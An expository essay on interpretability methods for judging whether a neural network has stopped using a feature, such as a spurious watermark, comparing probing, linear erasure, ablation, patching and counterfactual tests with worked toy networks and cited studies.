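# What It Means for a Neural Network to Stop Using a Feature

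## Features, use and the ways of testing for it

A neural network learns from examples which properties of an input go with which answers, and some of those properties may have nothing to do with the task. For instance, a classifier of chest X-rays can come to depend on the chest tubes of patients already under treatment instead of on signs of disease. Developers who discover such a dependence try to remove it, often by further training, and then have to check whether they succeeded. Researchers have several tests for this, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

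Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a case in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. A network trained on these pictures could do well by using the animal, the watermark or both. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network evidently relied on the watermark, because its score fell from 0.92 on new pictures with the same 80/20 pattern to 0.79 when half the pictures of each animal carried the watermark, which made it uninformative. With no watermarks at all, the network scored 0.86.

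Suppose the owner of this classifier retrains it on pictures where the watermark falls equally often on both animals, and wants to know whether it has stopped using the watermark. Clark and colleagues did not retrain a network, but they trained separate ones from scratch on such balanced pictures, and these scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. Similarly even scores after retraining would suggest that the classifier had stopped using the watermark, but they would not show whether some layer still registers it, or whether a little more training would make the classifier rely on it again. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) examines a classifier in which a watermark pulls predictions towards the class "rook", and asks whether one can fix the network so that it no longer relies on the mark.

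### What the word "feature" covers

Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as a watermark, a grassy background or a particular word. For each input, the network computes a large set of numbers called activations, and the trace a feature leaves in them is its representation. A component is any part of the network that someone can change separately, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of neurons). In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) stress that the features that matter causally need not correspond to individual neurons, and that finding the right directions requires tools that are not part of the network.

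In practice, researchers use the word "feature" less consistently. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, acknowledge that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things inside the network that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, nodes in a circuit, and the elements of a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead uses the word for a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes, and treats separately how later computations read it.

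How "feature" is defined affects the owner's question. If a feature is by definition something a layer encodes, then a watermark that leaves no trace is not a feature, and "the network no longer encodes this feature" is nearly a contradiction. If a feature is a single neuron, deleting that neuron removes the feature, even if the watermark still affects the answer through other neurons. Distinguishing the property of the input from its trace inside the network avoids both problems.

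A network encodes a feature when some readout can recover it from the activations, which is a weaker condition than using the feature. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four aspects of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is one that later stages could process, and later stages do use it. A state can have the first three and still have no effect on behaviour. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained to sort pictures of clothing, which the experimenters had tinted in ten colours. A simple readout could recover the colour from the activations even when the colours were random and did not help with the sorting.

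*DDB* (2025) calls a feature core if it determines the correct label, and spurious if it correlates with the label only because of a peculiarity of the dataset. In its example, a classifier must pick out blond people in celebrity portraits. Hair colour is core, but most of the blond people pictured are women with long hair, so sex and hair length are spurious features that the classifier can exploit. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a statistical version, in which the spurious attribute and the class label are dependent in the training data and independent in the test data. In the cat-and-dog case, the animal's shape is core and the watermark is spurious, and in the balanced test set the watermark no longer predicts the label.

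### A network as a causal model

All the tests for use lean on one way of describing a network, as a structural causal model. Such a model consists of variables and of equations that fix each variable from others. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network with two hidden layers in this form:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, which comes from outside the network. H₁ and H₂ are the activations of the two layers, and Y is the output. The network is deterministic, so a given input determines every activation and the output. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) calls such an input a "context".

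An intervention replaces one of the equations with a constant. To intervene on H₂, we replace H₂ = f₂(H₁) with H₂ = h, where h is a value we choose, and recompute everything downstream. This is usually written do(H₂ = h). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this access is unusual, because an economist or a neuroscientist can only measure and nudge a system roughly, whereas anyone with a network's weights can read and set each activation exactly. The equations describe only the network's computation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a language model this way in *The Hydra Effect*, but make clear that they are not claiming it has a causal picture of the world.

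Finding a causal link inside a network is not very informative by itself. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on single neurons finds a link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's connections. The informative questions are how large an effect is, which inputs it appears on, and which activation values cause it.

Four kinds of test recur in the literature.

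A readout, often called a probe, is a small separate model trained to predict the feature from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the network encodes the feature. The experimenter adds the readout, so its success doesn't show whether the network itself uses the information.

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measuring how the output changes. A large change suggests that the output depended on the component.

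Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing "the capital of France is". If patching in a component's activation from the same sentence about Italy changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries the difference between the two countries. The test does not show which components carry what the sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

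Attribution assigns each part of the input, or each component of the network, a share of the output. For images, the result is usually a heat map laid over the picture. Some methods compute the shares from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each pixel. Others compute them from many small perturbations.

Ablation and patching measure the same kind of quantity, which Mueller and colleagues write as

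m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the component, z₁ is its normal value on that input, z₂ is the value the experimenter puts in, and m is some measure of the output, such as the score for "dog". The result depends on the choice of z₂, so two experimenters who choose different values can get different answers for the same network and input.

### What a claim of stopping has to fix

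"The network has stopped using the watermark" is a comparison, although it looks like a statement about one network. It has no definite truth value until someone specifies four things.

Showing that a network has stopped using a feature requires two versions of the model, an earlier one that used the feature and a later one that does not. The later version alone is not enough, because a watermark can evidently disturb a network that never learned to rely on it. Clark and colleagues trained networks on unmarked pictures, and their score still fell from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.85 on the 80/20 pictures. So if the mark still shifts the retrained classifier's answers a little, the owner needs the old classifier's figures to judge whether the retrained one still relies on the mark.

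The claim must also specify a set of inputs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a horse-and-zebra classifier that had learned only to detect a watermark, calling every marked picture a zebra and every clean one a horse. It was right half the time on clean pictures but every time on the watermarked set, where the watermark indicated the correct label, so testing only on that set would have hidden the problem. For tests that change a network's internal values, Asiaee also asks that the range of interventions be stated, because an explanation that holds when a tenth of those values are swapped may fail when half are.

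A claim that a feature is no longer used may concern one component or the whole network, and either can stop using the feature while the other continues. If one neuron stops activating and a second takes over its function, the neuron has stopped using the feature but the network has not. Or an early layer may go on passing the watermark to a later one while the final answer no longer varies with it. Baker and colleagues find both standards in the study of brains and machines. Some researchers count a state as used only if it influences outward behaviour, while others require only that it influence another subsystem.

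Finally, the result depends on how the feature is defined. The watermark in the cat-and-dog pictures brightens a patch near the top of the image and also adds sharp edges there. A retrained network might stop responding to the edges but still respond to the brightness. Whether it has stopped using "the watermark" then depends on what the owner meant by the word. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) shows the same problem inside a network. It compares two candidate representations of one property, whether a language model knows the person or film that a question is about. One was an element of a sparse autoencoder, and the other was a direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. The two had the same label but behaved differently under the same tests. Che and Li conclude that a finding that a model uses a feature applies only to the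 representation, the place in the network and the kind of edit tested.

Even with all four settled, "use" can refer to one input or to a whole distribution of them. Joshi and colleagues distinguish an intervention's average effect over many prompts from whether a different activation would have changed the answer on a particular prompt. One can't be inferred from the other. If a watermark raises the dog score by 0.2 on dark pictures and lowers it by 0.2 on bright ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score on every picture. A feature may also determine the answer on one unusual picture in ten thousand and have almost no effect on average.

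Joshi and colleagues consider claims about a single input harder to support, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes. This seems too pessimistic for raw activations, since the network itself is a complete model and anyone can rerun it on the same picture with one activation changed. But the difficulty is real when the claim is about the watermark rather than neuron 512, because someone must first establish which activations represent the watermark and may get this wrong.

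### Three small networks

Trained networks are poor test cases for deciding what "use" means, because we are unsure how they work. Sharkey and colleagues recommend checking interpretability methods on toy networks with hand-written weights, whose mechanism is known in advance. Three such networks are enough to show where the accounts of use disagree. In each, W is 1 when the watermark is present and 0 when it is absent, a and b are neurons, and an output of 1 means "dog". S is the animal's shape, 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat.

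| Network | Equations | W = 0 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | a = W; b = W; output = min(1, a + b) | a = 0, b = 0, output 0 | a = 1, b = 1, output 1 |
| Standby | a = W; b = W(1 − a); output = a + b | a = 0, b = 0, output 0 | a = 1, b = 0, output 1 |
| Muted | a = W; output = S | a = 0, output S | a = 1, output S |

Duplicate has two active copies of the watermark, and the min keeps the output at 1 when both are on. Standby has one active copy, a, and one reserve, b, which the factor (1 − a) keeps at 0 while a is on. Philosophers of causation would call Duplicate a case of overdetermination, where two sufficient causes are active at once, and Standby a case of preemption, where one cause keeps another from acting. In Muted, neuron a still copies the watermark, but its outgoing weight is 0, so the answer depends only on the animal's shape.

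Ordinary neurons that cut off negative values could build all three networks, because for values of 0 and 1, W(1 − a) equals max(0, W − a), and min(1, a + b) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Duplicate and Standby give the same output for the same W, so nobody who saw only inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

Every equation is in plain view, so two people who disagree about whether Standby's b uses the watermark cannot be disagreeing about how the network works. They disagree about what use is. There are six accounts of when a feature has gone out of use:

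1. On the readout account, the network has dropped a feature when no readout can recover it from the activations.
2. On the output account, it has done so when changing the feature in the input no longer changes the output.
3. The removal account looks inside the network, and asks that taking out the feature's representation make no difference to the output.
4. The credit account asks that the feature's share of the output, as an attribution method computes it, be zero.
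5. On the actual-cause account, the feature must no longer be among the causes of the particular outputs the network gives, and a cause can count even if another stood ready to replace it.
6. The restoration account is about the future as well as the present, and counts a feature as dropped only if a small change, such as brief retraining, cannot easily bring the response back.

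## The view that a dropped feature can no longer be read out

The watermark can affect a network's output only through the activations. Suppose every path from the input to the output passes through one layer, and that layer's activations are the same with or without the watermark. The later layers then receive the same numbers either way and must produce the same output. This is true however the later layers work, which is why complete erasure looks like the safest evidence that a network has stopped using a feature.

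*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing features from activations, puts the argument in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the layer's activations H stand between the watermark W and the output Y, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(H; W)

because processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. When the right side is zero, so is the left.

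The argument needs two qualifications. The pixels contain the watermark, so early layers will nearly always encode it, and the account can only require its absence from some later layer that nothing bypasses. Zero mutual information also doesn't rule out that the watermark affects the activations. Suppose half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, the watermark is equally common on both, and a neuron is 1 for unmarked dogs and marked cats and 0 otherwise. The neuron alone tells us nothing about the mark, yet adding a mark to any picture changes the neuron's value. The guarantee holds only if adding the mark leaves each picture's activations unchanged, or at least if someone who knows the rest of the picture still can't read the mark from them.

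### Probes and control tasks

The usual test for whether a feature is absent is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and predicts that the feature is present when the sum is positive. Baker and colleagues attribute the preference for linear probes partly to a guess about what the next stage of a network could extract in one step. A more powerful probe can find information in more complicated formats, but it may also learn the task on its own, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

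Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on the representations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only learn by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

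*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is a poor imitation of language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. Another approach counts the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case from Voita and Titov in which accuracy was similar on the real and control labels, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but transmitting them took 85 and 470 kilobits respectively.

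Neither remedy deals with correlated features. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe for grammatical category may be recognising the word instead, because many words nearly always belong to one category. The cat-and-dog pictures have the same problem. If 80% of dogs and 20% of cats are marked, a probe that detects only the animal's shape can label every dog "marked" and every cat "unmarked" and be right 80% of the time, even if the layer has no trace of the watermark. The owner should therefore probe on pictures in which the same proportion of dogs and cats are marked.

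### Erasing a feature by projection

Once a probe has found a direction w that predicts the feature, an experimenter can remove it. The projection

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along w, and afterwards w·h′ is always zero.

A layer with two neurons might have average activations of (1, 1) on unmarked pictures and (4, 5) on marked ones. The difference between the averages is w = (3, 4), so w·w is 25. To remove this difference, we subtract from each activation h its component along w, which is (w·h)/(w·w) times w. For the unmarked average, w·h is 7, and subtracting 7/25 of w leaves (0.16, −0.12). For the marked average, w·h is 32, and subtracting 32/25 of w also leaves (0.16, −0.12), so the two groups now have the same average. However, every picture's activations now lie on a single line, and the subtraction also removes anything else the network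 encoded along (3, 4).

A trained probe's weights may not point along the difference between the two groups' averages, so a second probe can often still read the feature after the first probe's direction is projected out. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore keep training new probes and projecting out their directions until no linear probe beats guessing. They used this method to remove the difference between words with male and female associations from word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words). After 35 rounds, a linear probe's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still got 85.0%.

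*LEACE* replaces the repeated rounds with one formula. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no feature this requires removing only one direction, and the smallest edit that does so is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The formula rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, uses the projection P to pick out the direction that goes with the feature, and undoes the rescaling before subtracting.

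Ravfogel and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that erasing a feature just before a classifier's last layer keeps the decision from depending on it, because that layer is linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank two groups differently when their averages are the same. Suppose three marked pictures get dog scores of −1, −1 and 2, and three unmarked ones all get 0. Both groups average 0, even though the mark changed the score of every picture that has it.

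### Information that is present but idle

The converse claim, that a network uses whatever it still encodes, is much weaker. The four aspects that Baker and colleagues separate (information, usefulness, usable format and actual use) show where it can fail. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, which is useful, but in a format that needs much more processing. For a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode but irrelevant to finding the way out. A successful linear probe is evidence only of information in a usable format.

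Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this objection in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They took its final representation of each word, erased one grammatical property by repeated projection, and passed the result to the layer that predicts the word. If BERT relied on the property at that point, its predictions should get worse. Since any damage to the activations might worsen predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of words correctly before any erasure.

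| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

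Probes could read phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did no harm. Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random dimensions. The result for dependency is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal was almost as damaging.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance, and report a rank correlation of only 0.085. That figure is weak evidence because it is based on six properties. Their results on phrase boundaries are better evidence, though for a narrow claim. In BERT's last layer, with the word in view, the boundaries could be read out but were apparently unused, and one such case is enough to refute the general rule that an unused feature can't be read out. BERT does use phrase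 boundaries in some cases. When the experimenters hid the word, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after they erased phrase starts and to 56.2% after they erased phrase ends. Erasing the boundaries from some middle layers also hurt performance.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what could be decoded from a vision transformer and what affected its answer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch, plus a "CLS" token that gathers information for the final answer. They trained one to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly. They then used linear probes to read the count from single tokens, and activation patching to see which tokens could change the answer.

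In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens changed nothing. This is expected in the very last layer, because the classifier takes its answer from the CLS token and no later step could move the information there. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, yet patching it changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in between, the network is still writing new information into that token.

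Middle-layer object tokens affected the model's answer even though probes recovered the count from them poorly. Huang and Chang took the token of a square from an image with two objects and copied it to the same square in an image where it was alone. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although the square looked the same in both images. With more objects, copying a token often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it, which suggests that the tokens held rough information about the total. This is consistent with the guarantee about complete erasure, because a weak trace of the count remained in the tokens, but it shows that low probe accuracy is poor evidence that a network has stopped using a feature.

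A probe may also find a direction that matters without showing which parts of it matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break one layer's activations into 16,384 elements. They ranked these elements by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changed with each one. The top 100 on each list shared only 12 elements.

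They then ablated groups of 16 elements and counted how often the answer switched. Ablating elements high on both lists switched it for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for elements high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Ablating 54 elements from both lists switched 27%. When they ranked the elements on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the model did depend on the direction, but mostly through elements that were not high on the probe's list. The study covers one probe and one layer of one model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a similar gap between layers in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, where a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers but interventions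 had their largest effect at layer 5.

### How probes and erasures mislead

If a watermark probe fitted to the cat-and-dog classifier before retraining fails afterward, the representation may only have moved. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that monitor language models for things like private data, and found that they got worse after fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived in a different direction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) restored old probes in all nine cases of such drift by fitting a linear map, plus a constant shift, between the old and new activations. It also describes a case in which newly trained probes failed too, so the information was gone, at least in any form those probes could read.

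A fresh linear probe can still miss information in a nonlinear format, as the 85.0% result for word vectors shows. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time and then probed the layers after it. After erasure in any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers had evidently rebuilt a linear version from what remained. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a feature from every nonlinear readout while leaving the rest of the activations intact, and notes that in the worst case a network could encode information as a cipher does. Nobody can therefore fully check a claim that no readout can recover a feature. Researchers can show only that a certain class of probes fails, and how strong this evidence is depends on whether the later layers can compute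 anything those probes cannot.

Erasure can also remove too much. When *LEACE* repeated the BERT experiment for part of speech, its method removed 17 dimensions from a layer where repeated projection had removed 360. Erasing at layer 11 now did the most damage, instead of layer 6, so much of the earlier effect probably came from removing other information. The method also mattered in a larger language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Erasing part of speech from every layer raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE's method, and to 3.24 with a cruder one. Random erasure left the error at 0.69.

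More precise erasure does not solve the problem when the feature is correlated with the task. Consider the 80/20 pictures, with equal numbers of dogs and cats, and a layer with two neurons, one copying the shape S and the other the watermark W. The shape neuron averages 0.8 on marked pictures and 0.2 on unmarked ones, simply because most marked pictures show dogs. A linear erasure of the watermark has to make those averages equal. The LEACE formula sets the second neuron to a constant and changes the first to

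S − 0.6(W − 0.5)

The neuron's value is now 0.7 for marked dogs, 1.3 for unmarked dogs, −0.3 for marked cats and 0.3 for unmarked cats. Marked and unmarked images both average 0.5, so no linear probe can predict the watermark better than a constant guess. But the neuron's value now depends on the watermark, which it didn't before the erasure. If the next layer uses that neuron as the dog score, the erasure has created the dependence it was meant to remove.

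A different linear method would not help here, because S − 0.6W is the only combination of the two neurons that has no correlation with the watermark. This applies even to SPLINCE, a method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that also preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. Equalising the averages separately among dogs and among cats does help, because it removes the watermark neuron and leaves the shape neuron alone. The same paper proposes equalising averages within each class for tasks in general. Ravfogel and colleagues took a similar precaution by training each round's probe on examples from a single class.

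### The muted network

In all three small networks, neuron a copies W, so a probe can read the watermark perfectly. The readout account therefore implies that all three use the watermark. That is reasonable for Duplicate and Standby, but Muted's output is simply S, with no dependence on a.

A defender of the account could reply that only activations that feed into the output count. Neuron a does not, so Muted would not count as using the feature. This gives the right verdict, but it requires inspecting the weights to see which activations matter, and the account was attractive because a readout would make that unnecessary.

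The other reply defends the verdict on the grounds that information a network still encodes remains available, so the owner should not treat the feature as gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, give this reply some support. They trained a small language model on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then continued training on text that used only three of them. The model soon almost stopped producing the deleted expansions, but it continued to represent them internally as equivalent to the kept ones for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but until about step 100 it recovered French at once when French text returned. After that, its representations of French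 deteriorated and relearning became much harder.

So the information stayed available, though not indefinitely. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random drift in the weights, because the time it took grew with the inverse square of the learning rate, as expected from accumulated noise. But their models had not stopped using what they encoded. When deleted expansions appeared earlier in a text, the first model still used them to predict what came next, whereas neuron a in Muted has no such role.

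Testing for the kind of availability found in Muted requires a different check. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies it to image classifiers whose last layer makes poor use of what the earlier layers encode, freezing the earlier layers and retraining only the last one on 200 labelled pictures. One non-zero weight out of *a* would be enough to make the watermark affect Muted's answers again. Until further training or an engineer supplies that weight, adding the watermark to a picture or removing it does not change any answer.

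## The view that a dropped feature no longer changes the output

On the output account, Muted does not use the watermark, because changing the mark and nothing else never changes the answer.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, made this standard precise. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the feature Z had taken the value z, with everything else the same. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

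f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ and for all inputs, except perhaps some that have probability zero. To test the cat-and-dog classifier, its owner can paste the watermark onto copies of unmarked photographs and compare the two outputs for each.

The owner must first decide whether "output" means the label or the score behind it. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measure the effect of a visual cue by how far the predicted class's score drops when they remove the cue, and they point out that the label may stay the same. If the watermark raises a picture's dog score from 0.7 to 0.9 and the cutoff is 0.5, the label is "dog" with or without the watermark. The score is the safer standard because a shift that changes no labels in the test set could still change the label of a more ambiguous picture.

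### Average effects

Most tests report an average over many inputs. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the average effect of a yes-or-no feature W on a classifier f as

E[f(X) | do(W = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(W = 0)]

where E is the average over pictures, and do(W = 1) means that someone puts the watermark on every picture. Comparing the marked and unmarked pictures already in a dataset gives a different number. In the 80/20 pictures, for example, the shape neuron S averaged 0.6 higher on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but the mark's effect on it by the formula is zero.

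Effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average, and how far they cancel depends on the mix of pictures. Suppose the mark makes a classifier less sure of itself:

| Picture | Dog score without mark | Dog score with mark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Cat | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The average effect is zero if half the pictures show dogs and −0.18 if 80% do. But the mark moves every score by 0.3, and the owner would find this by averaging the absolute values of the effects. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies such measures to language models, defines the effect on a single text separately from the average effect.

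Sometimes nobody can make the edited pairs. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts from a product review how many readers will find it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" is easy, but reversing the sentiment of a long review is not. They therefore derive weaker conditions that anyone can check on ordinary data. When the label is a cause of the input, as the animal is of the picture, an invariant classifier must give marked dogs the same distribution of scores as unmarked dogs, and likewise for cats. The classifier in the table fails this check.

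Even if a network's scores have the same distribution with and without a mark, the mark may still change the output. Suppose half the dog pictures are dark and half are bright. Without the mark, the dark ones score 0.9 and the bright ones 0.7. Adding the mark swaps the two scores, so every picture's score changes but the distribution stays the same.

### Why accuracy does not measure dependence

Researchers more often measure reliance on spurious features by accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes the usual method, which divides the data into groups by label and spurious attribute, then measures accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The cat-and-dog pictures form four such groups. A classifier that calls every marked picture a dog and every unmarked one a cat is right on 80% of the 80/20 pictures, but it gets every unmarked dog and marked cat wrong, so its worst-group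 accuracy is zero. It would be right half the time on a balanced test set.

Both tests expose this extreme shortcut, but they count errors, and a feature can change the output without causing more of them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of programs that choose which algorithm to run on a problem, gives a formula that separates the two. Let h be the prediction, y the correct value, and h̄ the prediction averaged over the values of the spurious feature while the core feature stays fixed. Then

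E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

provided that, in the data used for the test, the spurious feature adds nothing to what the core feature reveals about y. The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes. A test of accuracy gives only the sum. If retraining cuts the first term on the right from 0.08 to 0.04 but raises the second from 0.02 to 0.03, the total error falls from 0.10 to 0.07 even though the network now depends more on the spurious feature.

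Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, found a gap of this kind. They asked language models which of two simulated patients should have priority, then changed only the fields in a patient's record that tracked membership of a hidden group. Ranking errors were similar under two different sets of labelled examples, at 27.3% and 25.8%, but changing the fields raised the chance of choosing the patient by 10.1 percentage points under one set and lowered it by 8.1 points under the other.

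Dependence on a feature need not be a fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted its choices by 24 points when the fields carried no information. When the fields were informative, it shifted them by 21 points, close to the 23-point shift of a statistical learner given the same examples. Under the output account, the model uses the fields in both cases, but whether it should use them is a separate judgment.

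Errors can also have causes other than a shortcut. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) notes that weak classifiers often fail because they have learned too little or confuse similar classes. It also describes two classifiers that recognised glasses accurately but relied on different features, some of them spurious. Worst-group accuracy is also an unstable way to rank remedies. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, was the second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++.

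### Checking shortcuts in text classifiers

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) screen for shortcuts by looking at errors and then test the remaining candidates by editing the text, so their results show how often the two methods disagree. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Another language model proposed 625 surface patterns as possible shortcuts, each with a short program to check whether a text contains it. Statistical filters left ten patterns that each correlated with a particular label. One was a negation word in the second sentence, which correlated with contradiction.

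The screen uses counterexamples, which for negation are sentence pairs that contain the negation word but are not contradictions. If the classifier predicts "contradiction" on these pairs more often than on pairs without the word, the pattern passes the screen. The extra errors might still have another cause, since sentences with negations may differ from other sentences in other ways.

To verify a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite texts so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. A program confirmed the removal, and a second language model checked the label. They then computed

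Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one that goes with the pattern. They counted the classifier as exploiting a pattern if its removal lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

All ten patterns passed the screen for both models, but verification confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Patterns of word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effects, from 11 to 15 points. Three patterns that BERT relied on changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points in every training run, which is fairly good evidence that RoBERTa did not depend on them.

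The evidence on the remaining pattern is much weaker. This pattern combined a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second, and it had the strongest association with its label of the ten. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as the 7.9 points for negation words. But the test had only 27 usable pairs, against 421 for negation, and the drop was not statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the low statistical power but still take the result as consistent with the models not exploiting the pattern, although it is equally consistent with the models exploiting it.

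Another experiment used BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with words such as "stupid" and "superb" as the patterns. Eight patterns passed the screen and were common enough to test, but none passed verification, and the average shift was only 0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless tried eight methods of debiasing the classifier against these patterns. Seven left its accuracy within half a point of the original 92.07%. The eighth, LEACE's linear erasure, removed the whole subspace associated with the patterns and lowered accuracy to 72.22%. On tweets, it lowered accuracy from 78.95% to 62.75%. These figures come from a single training run.

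Ravuru and Srivastava explain that erasing features the classifier did not exploit lowered its performance by 20 points because the erasure destroyed the representation of sentiment itself, which the task requires. Their edits had been much narrower. A rewrite could remove "superb" from a favourable review, but the review had to remain favourable. The test therefore showed that BERT did not depend on these particular words as long as the sentiment stayed the same, though it may still have used them as evidence of sentiment. When a word means nearly the same thing as the label, whether the network counts as using it depends on what "everything else the same" includes. A watermark is an easier case because someone can remove it without changing the animal.

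### When reliance fades during training

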